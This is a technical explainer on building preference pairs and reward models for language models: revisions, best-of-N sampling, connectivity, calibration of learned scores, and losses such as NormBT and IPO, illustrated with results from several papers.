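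A developer can also create similar pairs by improving an existing response. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to do this, called Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). Llama 3 8B, the model to be trained, writes a response. GPT-4 Turbo then revises it, changing as little as possible, and the revision becomes the preferred response. In one example, the original said that two restaurants in a table were in Paris, and the revision corrected the number to three.

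The comparison used four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. In one of them, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred response from scratch, so it came from the same model as in CLAIR but would not necessarily resemble the worse response. The last two columns give the largest improvement on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers.

| Pairs | Tokens in common | Characters to edit | Gain with DPO (points) | Gain with APO-zero (points) |
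|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 response and GPT-4 Turbo revision | 43% | 1,108 | +0.6 | +7.7 |
| Two Llama 3 responses | 39% | 1,258 | +4.0 | +4.7 |
| Two responses from other models | 18% | 1,203 | +1.1 | +0.8 |
| Llama 3 response and new GPT-4 Turbo response | 24% | 1,607 | −5.0 | −1.7 |

APO-zero is a training objective that explicitly raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. DPO only widens the difference between the two probabilities, so both can fall.

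With either objective, revisions worked much better than new responses from the same strong model. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to revisions having fewer irrelevant differences. But a revision is also closer to what Llama 3 would write, which may make it easier to learn from. The revisions were not especially minimal either. Turning a response into its revision took only 12% fewer edits than turning one Llama 3 response into another, independent one. The table shows the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen on the benchmark itself, which makes all the gains look larger. On a later version of the benchmark, the advantage of revisions over pairs of Llama 3 responses under APO-zero shrank from 3 points to 0.6.

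The weak result for revisions under DPO fits a finding by Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024). *Unintentional Unalignment* shows that DPO can make the preferred response less likely when the language model represents the two responses in similar ways, because lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the preferred one. A separate reward model does not have this problem because it assigns scores, not probabilities of generating text, but it has a different difficulty with similar pairs.

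### Weak updates from similar pairs

For a predicted gap of *d*, chosen minus rejected, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss for the final layer's weights *w* has length

(1 − σ(d)) · ‖φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)‖.

The first factor is the usual weight for prediction error. The second is the representation distance, the distance between the model's internal summaries of the two responses. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that under a smoothness assumption this distance also limits the gradient for the rest of the network.

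If the model ranks two nearly identical pieces of code in the wrong order by 1 logit, and their representations are 1 unit apart, the update has size 0.73. If it ranks a refusal and a harmful answer correctly by 2 logits, and their representations are 10 units apart, the update has size 1.2. The correctly ranked pair therefore changes the weights more. On the RewardBench test pairs, the reasoning category had both the smallest average distance and the smallest gradients.

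Xie and colleagues propose NormBT, which multiplies each pair's loss by

μ / ‖φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)‖,

where μ is a running average of the distance over recent batches. This keeps the average weight near 1 while similar pairs gain influence and dissimilar pairs lose it. They trained two small reward models on each of two datasets of 80,000 pairs.

| Base model and training data | Reasoning accuracy, standard loss | Reasoning accuracy, NormBT |
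|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7% | 76.9% |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 67.1% | 74.6% |

NormBT raised average accuracy over all categories by one to two points. Most of the additional correct predictions were on pairs with a small representation distance, as the theory predicts. Accuracy fell on some dissimilar pairs. With Llama on the Skywork data, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 83.8% on chat and from 89.9% to 88.8% on safety. On RewardBench 2, NormBT raised the average for one pair of models from 30.1% to 34.2%.

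Under the Bradley-Terry model, an efficient fit requires the effect of distance that Xie and colleagues describe as a bias, because a label carries more Fisher information about the weights when the feature difference is larger. If the model were correct and training ran to convergence on unlimited data, the standard loss would find the right weights without correction.

The correction makes more sense if judges don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. In He and Natenzon's model, the agreement rate depends on the gap divided by the distance. With the logistic curve and the representation distance as D, the gradient for *w* has length 1 − σ(d/D), with no separate factor for distance. NormBT removes the same factor, although it computes the error from *d* instead of d/D. If judges behave as He and Natenzon's model describes, labels on similar pairs should get the extra weight because trade-offs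 add less noise to them.

NormBT increases the weight of similar pairs, which is risky because some of them are near ties with almost random labels. It cannot distinguish these from pairs in which a small change makes a response clearly wrong.

### Comparisons across prompts

Judges normally compare responses to the same prompt, but the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't require this. A judge could see a student's question and another user's cooking question, each with its answer, and decide which response answers its question better. Such labels would put the scores for different prompts on a common scale, which same-prompt comparisons cannot do.

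Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, prove that if quality is normally distributed within each prompt, random pairs drawn across prompts have quality gaps at least as wide on average as random pairs from the same prompt. The gaps can be wider because some prompts get better answers than others. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 logit within each prompt, and the prompts' averages also have a standard deviation of 1 logit. Moving from same-prompt to cross-prompt pairs then widens the average gap from 1.1 to 1.6 logits and raises the average agreement rate from 73% to 78%.

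To test the idea, Sun and colleagues used existing reward models as judges and added label noise that depended only on the gap. They collected 40,000 labels on responses from each of six language models, trained new reward models on these labels, and measured how well each new model picked the best of 500 responses to a test prompt. Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs generally did better, even though the test compared only responses to the same prompt.

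Two further experiments varied the quality gap between responses to the same prompt. In the first, each prompt's pair consisted of the two middle-ranked responses out of ten. Training on same-prompt labels often failed to produce a useful reward model, while cross-prompt labels on the same responses worked much better. In the second, each pair consisted of the best and worst of the ten, and cross-prompt comparisons had little advantage. Randomly sampled pairs had average gaps close to those of the middle-ranked pairs, so cross-prompt comparisons may also help with ordinary datasets.

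These simulations assume that a cross-prompt comparison is no harder than a same-prompt comparison with an equal gap. Under Thurstone's model, it is probably harder, because responses to different prompts share less content and judges' impressions of them should be less correlated. In the example with equal variation within and between prompts, cross-prompt gaps are wider by a factor of √2. That advantage disappears under Thurstone's model if impressions have a correlation of 0.5 within a prompt and zero across prompts.

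In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to make both kinds of judgment and allowed them to call two responses equally good. The table shows how often the human judgments agreed.

| Task | Same prompt | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 69% | 62% |
| Helpful replies in dialogue | 70.1% | 68.8% |

People can compare responses to different prompts, but they did not agree more often when doing so, as they should have if the quality gaps were wider and the noise unchanged. The 7-point drop in agreement for summaries is plausible because a judge has to read two posts instead of one. The study collected 2,000 human comparisons. If these were spread evenly over the four conditions, that drop would be more than twice its standard error, while the difference for dialogue could easily be due to chance.

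## Pairs made by taking the best and worst of several samples

Developers can control the quality gap between two compared responses by changing how many responses they sample. In a common method, a language model writes N responses to a prompt, and a scorer picks the best as the chosen response. The rejected response is either the worst of the N or a random one of the others. With N = 2, this is an ordinary pairwise comparison.

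Suppose the true quality of responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 logit. If the scorer makes no mistakes, the average true gap within a pair depends on N as follows.

| Responses per prompt (N) | Best against random (logits) | Best against worst (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 64 | 2.4 | 4.7 |

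Taking the best and worst of N responses always produces a pair, even if all N are equally good, so developers often require a minimum gap in score. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese language models, describes drawing four responses per prompt and having another language model score them. The developers paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, and kept helpfulness pairs only if the top score was above 6 and the scores differed by at least 2. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

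*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a similar method, with four responses and a minimum gap of 1.0 on a combined score. It also required the chosen response to have the longer final answer, so answer length alone predicts every label in that dataset.

### The score that these pairs teach

A label made this way records which response came out on top of a sampling procedure. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* works out what a reward model learns from such labels. Let p₊(A) be the probability that response A turns up as the chosen response, and p₋(A) the probability that it turns up as the rejected one. If the procedure draws the two responses independently, then among pairs that contain A and B, the odds that A is the chosen one are

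p₊(A) p₋(B) / (p₊(B) p₋(A)).

The log of these odds is log [p₊(A) / p₋(A)] − log [p₊(B) / p₋(B)]. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with each response's score equal to the log of how often it is chosen relative to how often it is rejected. The data fit the model exactly, without any assumption about how judges perceive quality.

A Bradley-Terry model can fail to fit the preference data when one response depends on the other, as when a developer creates the chosen response by revising the rejected one. Training then finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the observed preference rates, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, the predicted preference rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the data fitted the model and 6.6 points when they did not.

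Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, apply this result to the recipe. They start with a version in which the rejected response is a fresh sample from the same language model, independent of the N candidates. Let F be a response's quality rank, so that a response with F = 0.9 is better than 90% of samples. All N candidates fall below rank F with probability F^N, so the best one has density N F^(N−1) at that rank. The fresh sample has density 1 at every rank. When no single response is likely to come up twice, the learned score is therefore log N + (N − 1) log F, and the learned gap between responses with ranks F and F′ is

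(N − 1) log(F / F′).

If the rejected response is instead the worst of another N samples, the learned reward gap between two responses is (N − 1) times the difference between the log odds of their ranks. The table compares a response at rank 0.9 with one at rank 0.5.

| N | Learned gap, random rejected response (logits) | Predicted preference rate | Learned gap, worst rejected response (logits) |
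|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 64% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 85% | 6.6 |
| 8 | 4.1 | 98% | 15.4 |

Every row has the same two responses with the same scores, and only the method of making pairs differs. A reward model trained on such pairs can therefore rank responses correctly without the gaps between its rewards measuring how often people would prefer one response to the other.

The recipe also changes the policy. Suppose reinforcement learning starts from the language model that supplied the samples, with a penalty coefficient β of 1. When the rejected response is picked at random, substituting the learned score into the closed form for the best policy gives π_ref multiplied by F^(N−1), up to a constant. This is the distribution of the best of N samples, so a single response from the trained policy would have the same distribution as the response picked by best-of-N sampling from the original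 model. With β at 0.5 and N at 8, the policy would match the best of 15.

In practice, both responses usually come from the same N candidates. A perfect scorer then always labels the better one as chosen, so the learned gaps have no limit. If the best of N candidates is instead paired with a fresh sample, the fresh sample is sometimes better. This happens in a third of pairs at N = 2 and a ninth at N = 8. In those pairs the worse response is labeled as chosen, which keeps the learned gaps finite.

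Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the scores have a fixed limit, the two versions' learned gaps converge as N grows. The mean squared difference falls at least as fast as 1/(N − 1) for random rejected responses. For the worst of N, the bound falls exponentially, but at a rate set by the chance of sampling the single best and single worst possible responses. That chance is tiny for text, so this bound guarantees little at any practical N.

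### Margin and connectivity

A wide learned gap, which Pukdee and colleagues call a margin, makes a pair easy to rank because a moderate error cannot reverse the order. But the reward model also has to learn the gap from pairs that may look quite different from the ones it will face later. Connectivity measures how well the training pairs cover those differences. For two candidate reward functions f and g, let Δf and Δg be the gaps they predict for a pair. Then

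connectivity = the smallest value, over all f and g, of (average of (Δf − Δg)² on training pairs) / (average of (Δf − Δg)² on test pairs).

If connectivity is 0.01, the squared disagreement between two reward functions can be 100 times as large on the test pairs as on the training pairs. Suppose the training data only compare the polite email draft with the rude reply, and the test compares the polite draft with the stiffer one. Two reward functions could then agree on every training pair but score the stiffer draft differently, so connectivity is zero.

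A reward model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in the gap is smaller than the gap itself. From this, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* derives a guarantee for any threshold k above zero:

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a target gap of at least k) − C / (k² × connectivity).

The target gap is the gap the reward model would learn from unlimited data, and C falls as the number of training pairs grows. If all target gaps double, k can double too, which cuts the last term to a quarter of its size.

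The same paper measures both quantities on four public datasets. For each dataset, the researchers trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs and tested it on pairs from UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average learned gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

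SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers, did better than the two safety-related datasets even though its learned gaps were narrower, which suggests that coverage matters. This evidence is weak because the datasets differ in many other ways, and PKU-SafeRLHF has slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity.

Raising N widens every learned gap roughly in proportion, but it also narrows the range of comparisons. When the recipe pairs the best response with the worst, 75% of pairs at N = 2 include a response from the middle half of the quality range. That share falls to 20% at N = 8 and 2% at N = 16. As N grows, almost every pair links an excellent response to a terrible one, and connectivity falls exponentially if the test includes middling responses. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a larger N widens gaps but lowers connectivity.

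The trade-off is less clear when the rejected response is a fresh random sample. Pukdee and colleagues prove an exponentially small lower bound on connectivity, but their upper bound includes a term that does not shrink with N. If the test pairs are also ordinary samples, connectivity cannot fall below one half. This follows from how the difference between two reward functions' scores varies across responses. Between the two responses in a test pair, the average squared gap in this difference is twice its variance. In a training pair, it is at least the variance, because the random rejected response contributes that much whatever the chosen response is.

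A large N still worsens the guarantee in this case through the constant C, which grows exponentially with the widest gap the reward model has to represent. Other guarantees worsen with the range of rewards for the same reason. Pukdee and colleagues hold the limit on scores fixed as N grows, although the target gaps eventually exceed any fixed limit.

### How many responses to draw

Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of N in a synthetic setting with 16 prompts and the same 16 possible responses to each. They drew the rejected response independently at random and measured accuracy on all pairs equally. With few training pairs, larger values of N gave higher accuracy. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 was at least as accurate as larger values, and with 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

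Connectivity could at most have halved here, so it probably doesn't explain such a large difference. A simpler reason may be that poor responses are almost never chosen when N is large. With 131,072 pairs and N = 2, the third-worst response to a prompt is chosen about 160 times and the second-worst about 96 times, while each is rejected about 512 times, so we can tell which is better. With N = 8, neither is likely to be chosen even once, so we can't learn their order from the data.

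The crossover did not appear on real prompts from UltraFeedback. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the responses, and an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, picked the best and relabelled the test pairs. Larger N helped when there were few pairs, but the differences faded as the number of pairs grew. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. Best-against-worst pairs beat best-against-random pairs when there were few pairs and did about as well when there were many.

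Pukdee and colleagues suggest that the crossover is missing because the UltraFeedback test does not weight all comparisons equally. The amount of data may matter too, since the 8,192 pairs in the artificial world amount to 32 for every combination of prompt and response, far more than any collection of real text provides. Developers also rarely need a reward model to rank bad responses against each other.

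Based on these results, Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when preference labels are scarce and a small N when they are cheap. Whether that advice holds depends on how one counts labels. They say that finding the best of N samples takes log₂ N comparisons, or four for N = 16, but this is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes N − 1 comparisons in total, or 15.

| | 2,048 pairs, N = 16 | 8,192 pairs, N = 2 |
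|---|---|---|
| Responses to generate | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Comparisons by a judge | 30,720 | 8,192 |

The larger N needs twice as many responses and almost four times as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy, and the recipe doesn't train on most of those comparisons. A large N saves labour only if a judge can pick the best of 16 at a glance. Pukdee and colleagues mention images as a case where this may be possible, but it seems less likely for 16 long answers.

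### Which responses to sample

The learned gap between two responses depends on their ranks, which in turn depend on what else the language model generates. If two responses have ranks 0.9 and 0.5, 40% of samples fall between them, and the learned gap at N = 8 is 4.1 logits. If the language model rarely generated responses of intermediate quality, the same two responses might have ranks 0.9 and 0.85, and the gap would shrink to 0.4 logits. Pukdee and colleagues call the share of samples between two responses the between mass, and advise developers to sample so that it is large for the pairs the reward model must later tell apart.

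For safety, this means sampling many mediocre but harmless responses, which lie between harmful and good ones. For mathematics, it means using a language model that often produces nearly correct solutions. For general use, it means sampling responses that range widely from middling to good.

The between mass predicts the learned gap only roughly, because the formula depends on the ratio of the ranks. At N = 8, the learned rewards of two responses at ranks 0.2 and 0.1 differ by 4.9 logits, while those of two responses at ranks 1.0 and 0.9 differ by 0.7, although 10% of samples lie between the two responses in both cases. Using a random rejected response thus stretches differences among bad responses and compresses differences among good ones, and the differences among good ones matter more to a policy that is already good. Pairing the best with the worst stretches differences equally at both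 ends of the quality range.

To test the advice, Pukdee and colleagues made the sampler favour or avoid responses from one band of the score range. They then built 512 best-against-random pairs with N = 4 and trained a reward model on them.

- On PKU-SafeRLHF, favouring low-scoring responses gave the clearest improvement, and favouring high-scoring ones lowered accuracy substantially.
- On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, avoiding the middle of the range helped and favouring the top hurt.
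- On UltraFeedback, favouring any band from the lower middle to the top lowered accuracy, while avoiding bands in that region raised it.

The safety result is what the principle predicts. Pukdee and colleagues use the distribution of scores to explain the mathematics result, which at first seems to contradict the advice to sample nearly correct solutions. The sampled solutions already clustered around a score of 25, the average for correct test answers, while wrong answers averaged about 15. Thinning out the cluster moved samples into the range between them. This is plausible, but they needed to see the scores to explain the result, so a developer could not easily have predicted which band to avoid.

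The reward model that labelled the mathematics pairs also often scored wrong solutions above correct ones. Pukdee and colleagues excluded these cases by requiring the correct solution to score at least 2 points higher, so their experiment leaves out the problems on which the reward model was least reliable.

Sampling from a much better language model can also backfire. In one experiment, *Chasing the Tail* (2025) had GPT-4.1 label pairs of responses written either by the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, or by the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper then trained a reward model on each set of labels and used each reward model to train the policy.

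| Source of the compared responses | Policy's win rate | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

The between-mass principle offers one explanation. If nearly all of Gemini's responses are better than anything the policy writes, few of them fall between the policy's good and bad responses. Adding Gemini's responses to the policy's samples raised the win rate but not the score on HealthBench, a set of health questions with detailed marking criteria. *Chasing the Tail* attributes the higher win rate to superficial features that language model judges rate highly.

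### When the scorer makes mistakes

In the experiments on N and on reshaped sampling, the scorer's ratings defined the quality that the reward model had to learn, so no label was wrong. Wide gaps help there only by making it easier to learn which response is better. When the scorer is imperfect, they also make the labels more reliable.

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) used the recipe this way two years earlier in *West-of-N* (the name combines "worst" and "best"). They trained a scorer on half of a dataset of human comparisons, had a language model write 64 responses to each of the remaining prompts, and used the scorer to pick the best and worst. They then trained a new reward model on equal numbers of human pairs and these artificial pairs. The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts. In the last column, each reward model picks the best of 64 new summaries, and a separately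 trained judge compares that pick with a single random summary.

| Training data | Accuracy on human labels | Win rate of the best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human pairs | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| With pairs of two random samples added | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| With best-against-random pairs added | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| With best-against-worst pairs added | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Adding artificial pairs made from only two samples (N = 2) slightly harmed the reward model, because many pairs were near ties and the scorer mislabeled many of them. The benefit grew with N, and so did GPT-4's agreement with the labels. Accuracy rose by up to about 2.3 points, compared with about 1 point in an earlier study that doubled the amount of human data. Pairing the best sample with a random one lowered accuracy here, but Pukdee and colleagues found that, with plentiful data, it worked about as well as pairing the best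 with the worst. The scorer's mistakes are a likely reason for the difference.

Part of the improvement may come from the scorer's design. It evaluated both responses together, which tends to be more accurate than scoring each one separately, and reached 72.5% accuracy on the human labels. The new reward model, which learned from the scorer, had to score responses separately so that it could be used in reinforcement learning. It reached the same accuracy.

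Pace and colleagues also prove that if the scorer's predicted preference rates are never off by more than ε, the labels are correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε as N grows. They assume that the language model can produce some pair on which the true preference is certain. If the widest true gap among its responses is 2 logits, judges agree on that pair only 88% of the time, and the guarantee drops to 0.88 − 2ε.

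Assuming that the error never exceeds ε also rules out the main danger of a large N, finding responses that the scorer badly misjudges. Pace and colleagues looked for this problem and found no sign of it up to N = 64. In DPO, however, *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one stopped improving the policy as the number of samples grew.

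Keeping only the artificial pairs that the scorer was most confident about improved the results further. An earlier study had found that the same kind of filter made reward models worse when people had labeled the pairs. Pace and colleagues suggest that near ties remain useful when humans label them, because a human label adds new evidence about what people prefer. A scorer's label on a near tie is only a guess that the scorer could already make.

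The method can also be repeated in rounds, with each new reward model picking the next pairs from the latest policy's responses. In *West-of-N*, further rounds lowered accuracy on the human test pairs but improved the quality of the best-of-64 picks. The human pairs contained responses that the policy was very unlikely to write, so they had become a poor test of how well the reward model judged the policy's own responses.

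In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) update the reward model during reinforcement learning, using the responses the policy already generates. Their method, SAVE, estimates the average score for each prompt and sorts responses into those above and those below it. At first it ignores responses that score close to the average, but it gradually lowers the required distance as training proceeds, so the gaps it learns from start wide and become narrower. Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. Because the reward model supplies its own labels, the updates add no new evidence about human preferences, and a response it wrongly scores above the average has its score pushed further up.

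## Calibration of the learned scores, and labels that record strength

A reward model can rank responses correctly and still get the size of the gaps between their scores wrong. The learned gap between the same two responses can grow from 0.6 to 4.1 logits just because the developer drew eight samples per prompt instead of two. A developer has to compare the model's predictions with actual choices to find out whether a predicted gap of 1 logit corresponds to a 73% preference rate.

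### Testing calibration

The developer first has the reward model score both responses in many held-out pairs and uses the logistic function to turn each predicted gap into a predicted preference rate. The next step is to sort the pairs into bins by predicted rate and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of labels that agree. The expected calibration error averages the differences:

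calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) · |observed rate in bin b − average predicted rate in bin b|,

where n_b of the n pairs fall into bin b.

Datasets usually store the chosen response first. In such a dataset, a test that measured how often the label favours the first response would find a rate of 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating how uncertain reward models are, therefore adds a copy of every pair with the responses swapped and the label reversed. Counting how often the label favours the higher-scoring response also solves this problem.

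Suppose a reward model ranks every pair correctly but doubles every gap.

| Share of test pairs | True gap (logits) | Predicted gap (logits) | Predicted rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 40% | 1 | 2 | 88% | 73% |
| 20% | 2 | 4 | 98% | 88% |

This model matches 72% of the labels, and no model could do better, because judges themselves disagree on the rest. But it expects to match 84%, and its calibration error is 0.12. Halving all its scores would reduce the error to zero without changing a single ranking. (Lin and colleagues' "calibrated accuracy" would instead reward the doubled scores.)

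Small test sets inflate the calibration error, because chance differences in either direction count as errors. With 100 pairs in each bin and a true preference rate of 73%, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of about 0.035.

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that ignores the overall scale, the correlation between the absolute true and predicted gaps. The model with doubled gaps would score a perfect 1. A model that got every gap's size right but its direction wrong would also score 1, so they use the measure alongside accuracy. Calculating it exactly requires the true gaps, which are known only in simulations.

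### How well calibrated reward models are

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) plotted accuracy against the predicted gap for reward models trained on Anthropic's conversations with crowdworkers. A model trained only on helpfulness data followed the logistic curve very closely, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident.

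They had left out comparisons in which the crowdworker chose the weakest strength of preference, which affects what the calibrated scores mean. Suppose a judge perceives a true gap of 1 logit with the usual logistic noise, and the developer keeps the label only if the perceived gap is more than 1 logit in either direction. The developer then keeps a label favouring the better response in 50% of cases and one favouring the worse response in 12%, and discards the rest. Among the kept labels, the better response wins 81% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.43 logits. A reward model that matched these labels perfectly would overstate how often people prefer the better response when they have to choose.

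More recent measurements vary widely. In *RewardUQ*, reward models built on the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 had calibration errors below 0.1 on RewardBench. The smaller model's predictions clustered around 50% and were slightly overconfident when they clearly favored one response. *RewardUQ* excluded training settings that gave a calibration error above 0.05 on validation data, so models trained without this filter might be less well calibrated.

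*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.27 on RewardBench for a baseline with 32 billion parameters. A model that predicts a probability for each quality rating had an error of 0.11, and a further training method reduced it to 0.05. Accuracy also rose, from 70% to 81% and then 91%, so the better calibration did not come from rescaling alone. The test grouped the ratings into bad, normal and good, so its errors are hard to compare with errors from a test on score gaps.

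A developer can also correct the scale after training. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on ordinary users' interactions with chatbots, fits the formula

predicted rate = σ(a · gap + b)

to half of a test set and measures calibration on the other half. The error was below 0.03. The constant *a* corrects scores that are uniformly too spread out or too compressed. It cannot fix a model that is overconfident about code and underconfident about tone.

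Benchmark labels are also a poor substitute for preference rates. RewardBench labels identify the correct or better response, but not the share of people who would choose it. If 73% of judges prefer the better response but the benchmark always labels it as the winner, a reward model that correctly predicts 73% looks underconfident. A low calibration error on such a benchmark shows that the model's predicted probabilities match how often it picks the labeled winner, not that they match the share of people who prefer that response.

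Some papers use "calibrated" in another sense. *InfAlign* (2024) calls a reward model calibrated if a response's score equals its rank among responses to the same prompt. By this definition, a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data was miscalibrated on most of the ten prompts examined, and the distortion varied from prompt to prompt. Converting scores to ranks would remove the distortion but also erase the difference between a near tie and a wide gap.

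### When every label agrees

The training pairs can leave the scale of the learned scores undefined. Suppose a developer compares good drafts only with gibberish, and every judge picks the draft. If one feature distinguishes the two and differs by 1 in every pair, the loss per label is log(1 + e^(−w)), where *w* is the feature's weight. The loss is 0.13 at a weight of 2, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. Every increase in the weight lowers the loss, so no finite weight fits best.

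Statisticians call this problem separation, and a single contrary label removes it. If one judge in 100 picks the gibberish, the best-fitting weight is ln 99, or about 4.6.

Developers avoid infinite scores by stopping training early or by penalising large weights, but the stopping point or the penalty determines the scale of the scores. Suppose a single weight, w, equals the score gap between two responses, and the developer adds w²/2 to the total loss. The fitted gap is 3.4 logits with 100 unanimous labels and 7.2 logits with 10,000, although the judges agreed completely in both cases.

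Separation can occur even when the responses are close in quality. Most pairs have only one label, and a model with more weights than training pairs can usually fit every label, including random labels on near ties. Without some restraint, training will push the score gaps on near ties towards infinity too.

Azar, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, explain why this is dangerous for DPO. The best policy multiplies the relative odds of two responses by e^(gap/β). If all the labels favour response A, the fitted gap is infinite, and the best policy never produces response B, however large β is. The penalty meant to keep the policy close to the reference model then has no effect. This can happen even if the true preference rate is only 80%, since the rate can't be inferred from one label.

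Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the loss

(h − 1/(2β))²,

where *h* is the log-ratio log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] for the chosen response minus the same log-ratio for the rejected one. At a β of 0.1, the loss is lowest when *h* is 5, so that training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by 148. Pushing them further apart raises the loss. If a share *p* of judges prefer A, the average loss is lowest when A's log-ratio exceeds B's by (2p − 1)/(2β), which is finite even when *p* is 1.

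Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, point out that separate reward models have the same problem because they use the same loss. But a loss with a finite optimum, such as IPO's, does not guarantee a better policy. Their 7-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 6.50 out of 10 on MT-Bench after training with IPO, compared with 7.40 after DPO and 6.84 before any preference training.

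### When every pair is a near tie

When the compared responses are nearly tied, the best-fitting scale is finite, but many labels are needed to estimate it precisely. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 labels on pairs that are 0.2 logits apart and wants to estimate the factor that converts a difference in some feature into logits. If the true factor is 1, the estimate has a standard error of 0.32. With 1,000 labels on pairs 2.4 logits apart, the standard error would be 0.05.

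The uncertainty grows when the reward model scores responses that are further apart in quality. If two responses are truly 4 logits apart, a factor one standard error too low gives a predicted gap of 2.7 logits, and a factor one standard error too high gives 5.3. With a gap of 2.7 logits, 6% of judges would pick the worse response, and with a gap of 5.3, 0.5% would.

### Using scores outside the training range

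If judges followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the reward model had the right features, scores learned from pairs in one range of quality gaps would also be correct for pairs in another, apart from this random error. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that when judges depart from the Bradley-Terry model, the fit is closest where training pairs are most common.

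Lapses compress the scores of a reward model trained on wide pairs, while a model trained on near ties underestimates how often judges pick the worse response in a wide pair. At a lapse rate of 3%, its scale is only 6% too small, so it predicts a gap of 5.6 logits when the true gap is 6. A gap of 5.6 logits implies that judges pick the worse response once in 280 comparisons, but lapses raise the actual rate to once in 31.

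Connectivity can also be poor, for example when a reward model trained on comparisons between fluent text and gibberish has to compare two fluent answers, one of which contains a factual error. Rescaling the scores cannot fix this.

Reinforcement learning deliberately pushes a policy toward responses that score higher than those in the training data. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less well calibrated at high scores. Accuracy also fell when both responses in a pair scored above a threshold, and fell further as they raised the threshold. They suggest this happens because good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have a small gap between them. The last of these would lower accuracy even for a perfect reward model. To address the problem, they collect new comparisons from the improved policy.

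### What the scale does to the policy

Scaling all rewards by the same factor has the same effect as changing the penalty coefficient β, so a developer can compensate for it. Uneven distortion is more harmful because it can change which policy earns the higher average reward, even when it preserves the order of the answers. Suppose a bad answer is 3 logits worse than an acceptable one, which is 1 logit worse than an excellent one. Measured from the bad answer, a policy that gives the bad and excellent answers equally often earns an average reward of 2, while one that always gives the acceptable answer earns 3. If the reward model compresses the 3-logit gap to 0.8, the averages become 0.9 and 0.8, and reinforcement learning favours the first policy.

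The spread of the scores also affects how fast the policy learns. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the push on a response's unnormalised log-probability is

π(y | x) · (r(x, y) − average reward for the prompt).

If the policy produces two responses equally often and their scores differ by 2, the push on each has size 0.5. If the scores differ by 0.1, the push has size 0.025, and learning starts 20 times more slowly. A policy can therefore learn slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model if the model gives similar scores to everything the policy writes. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* cites findings by Razin and colleagues (2025) that language models learn more effectively from rewards with high variance.

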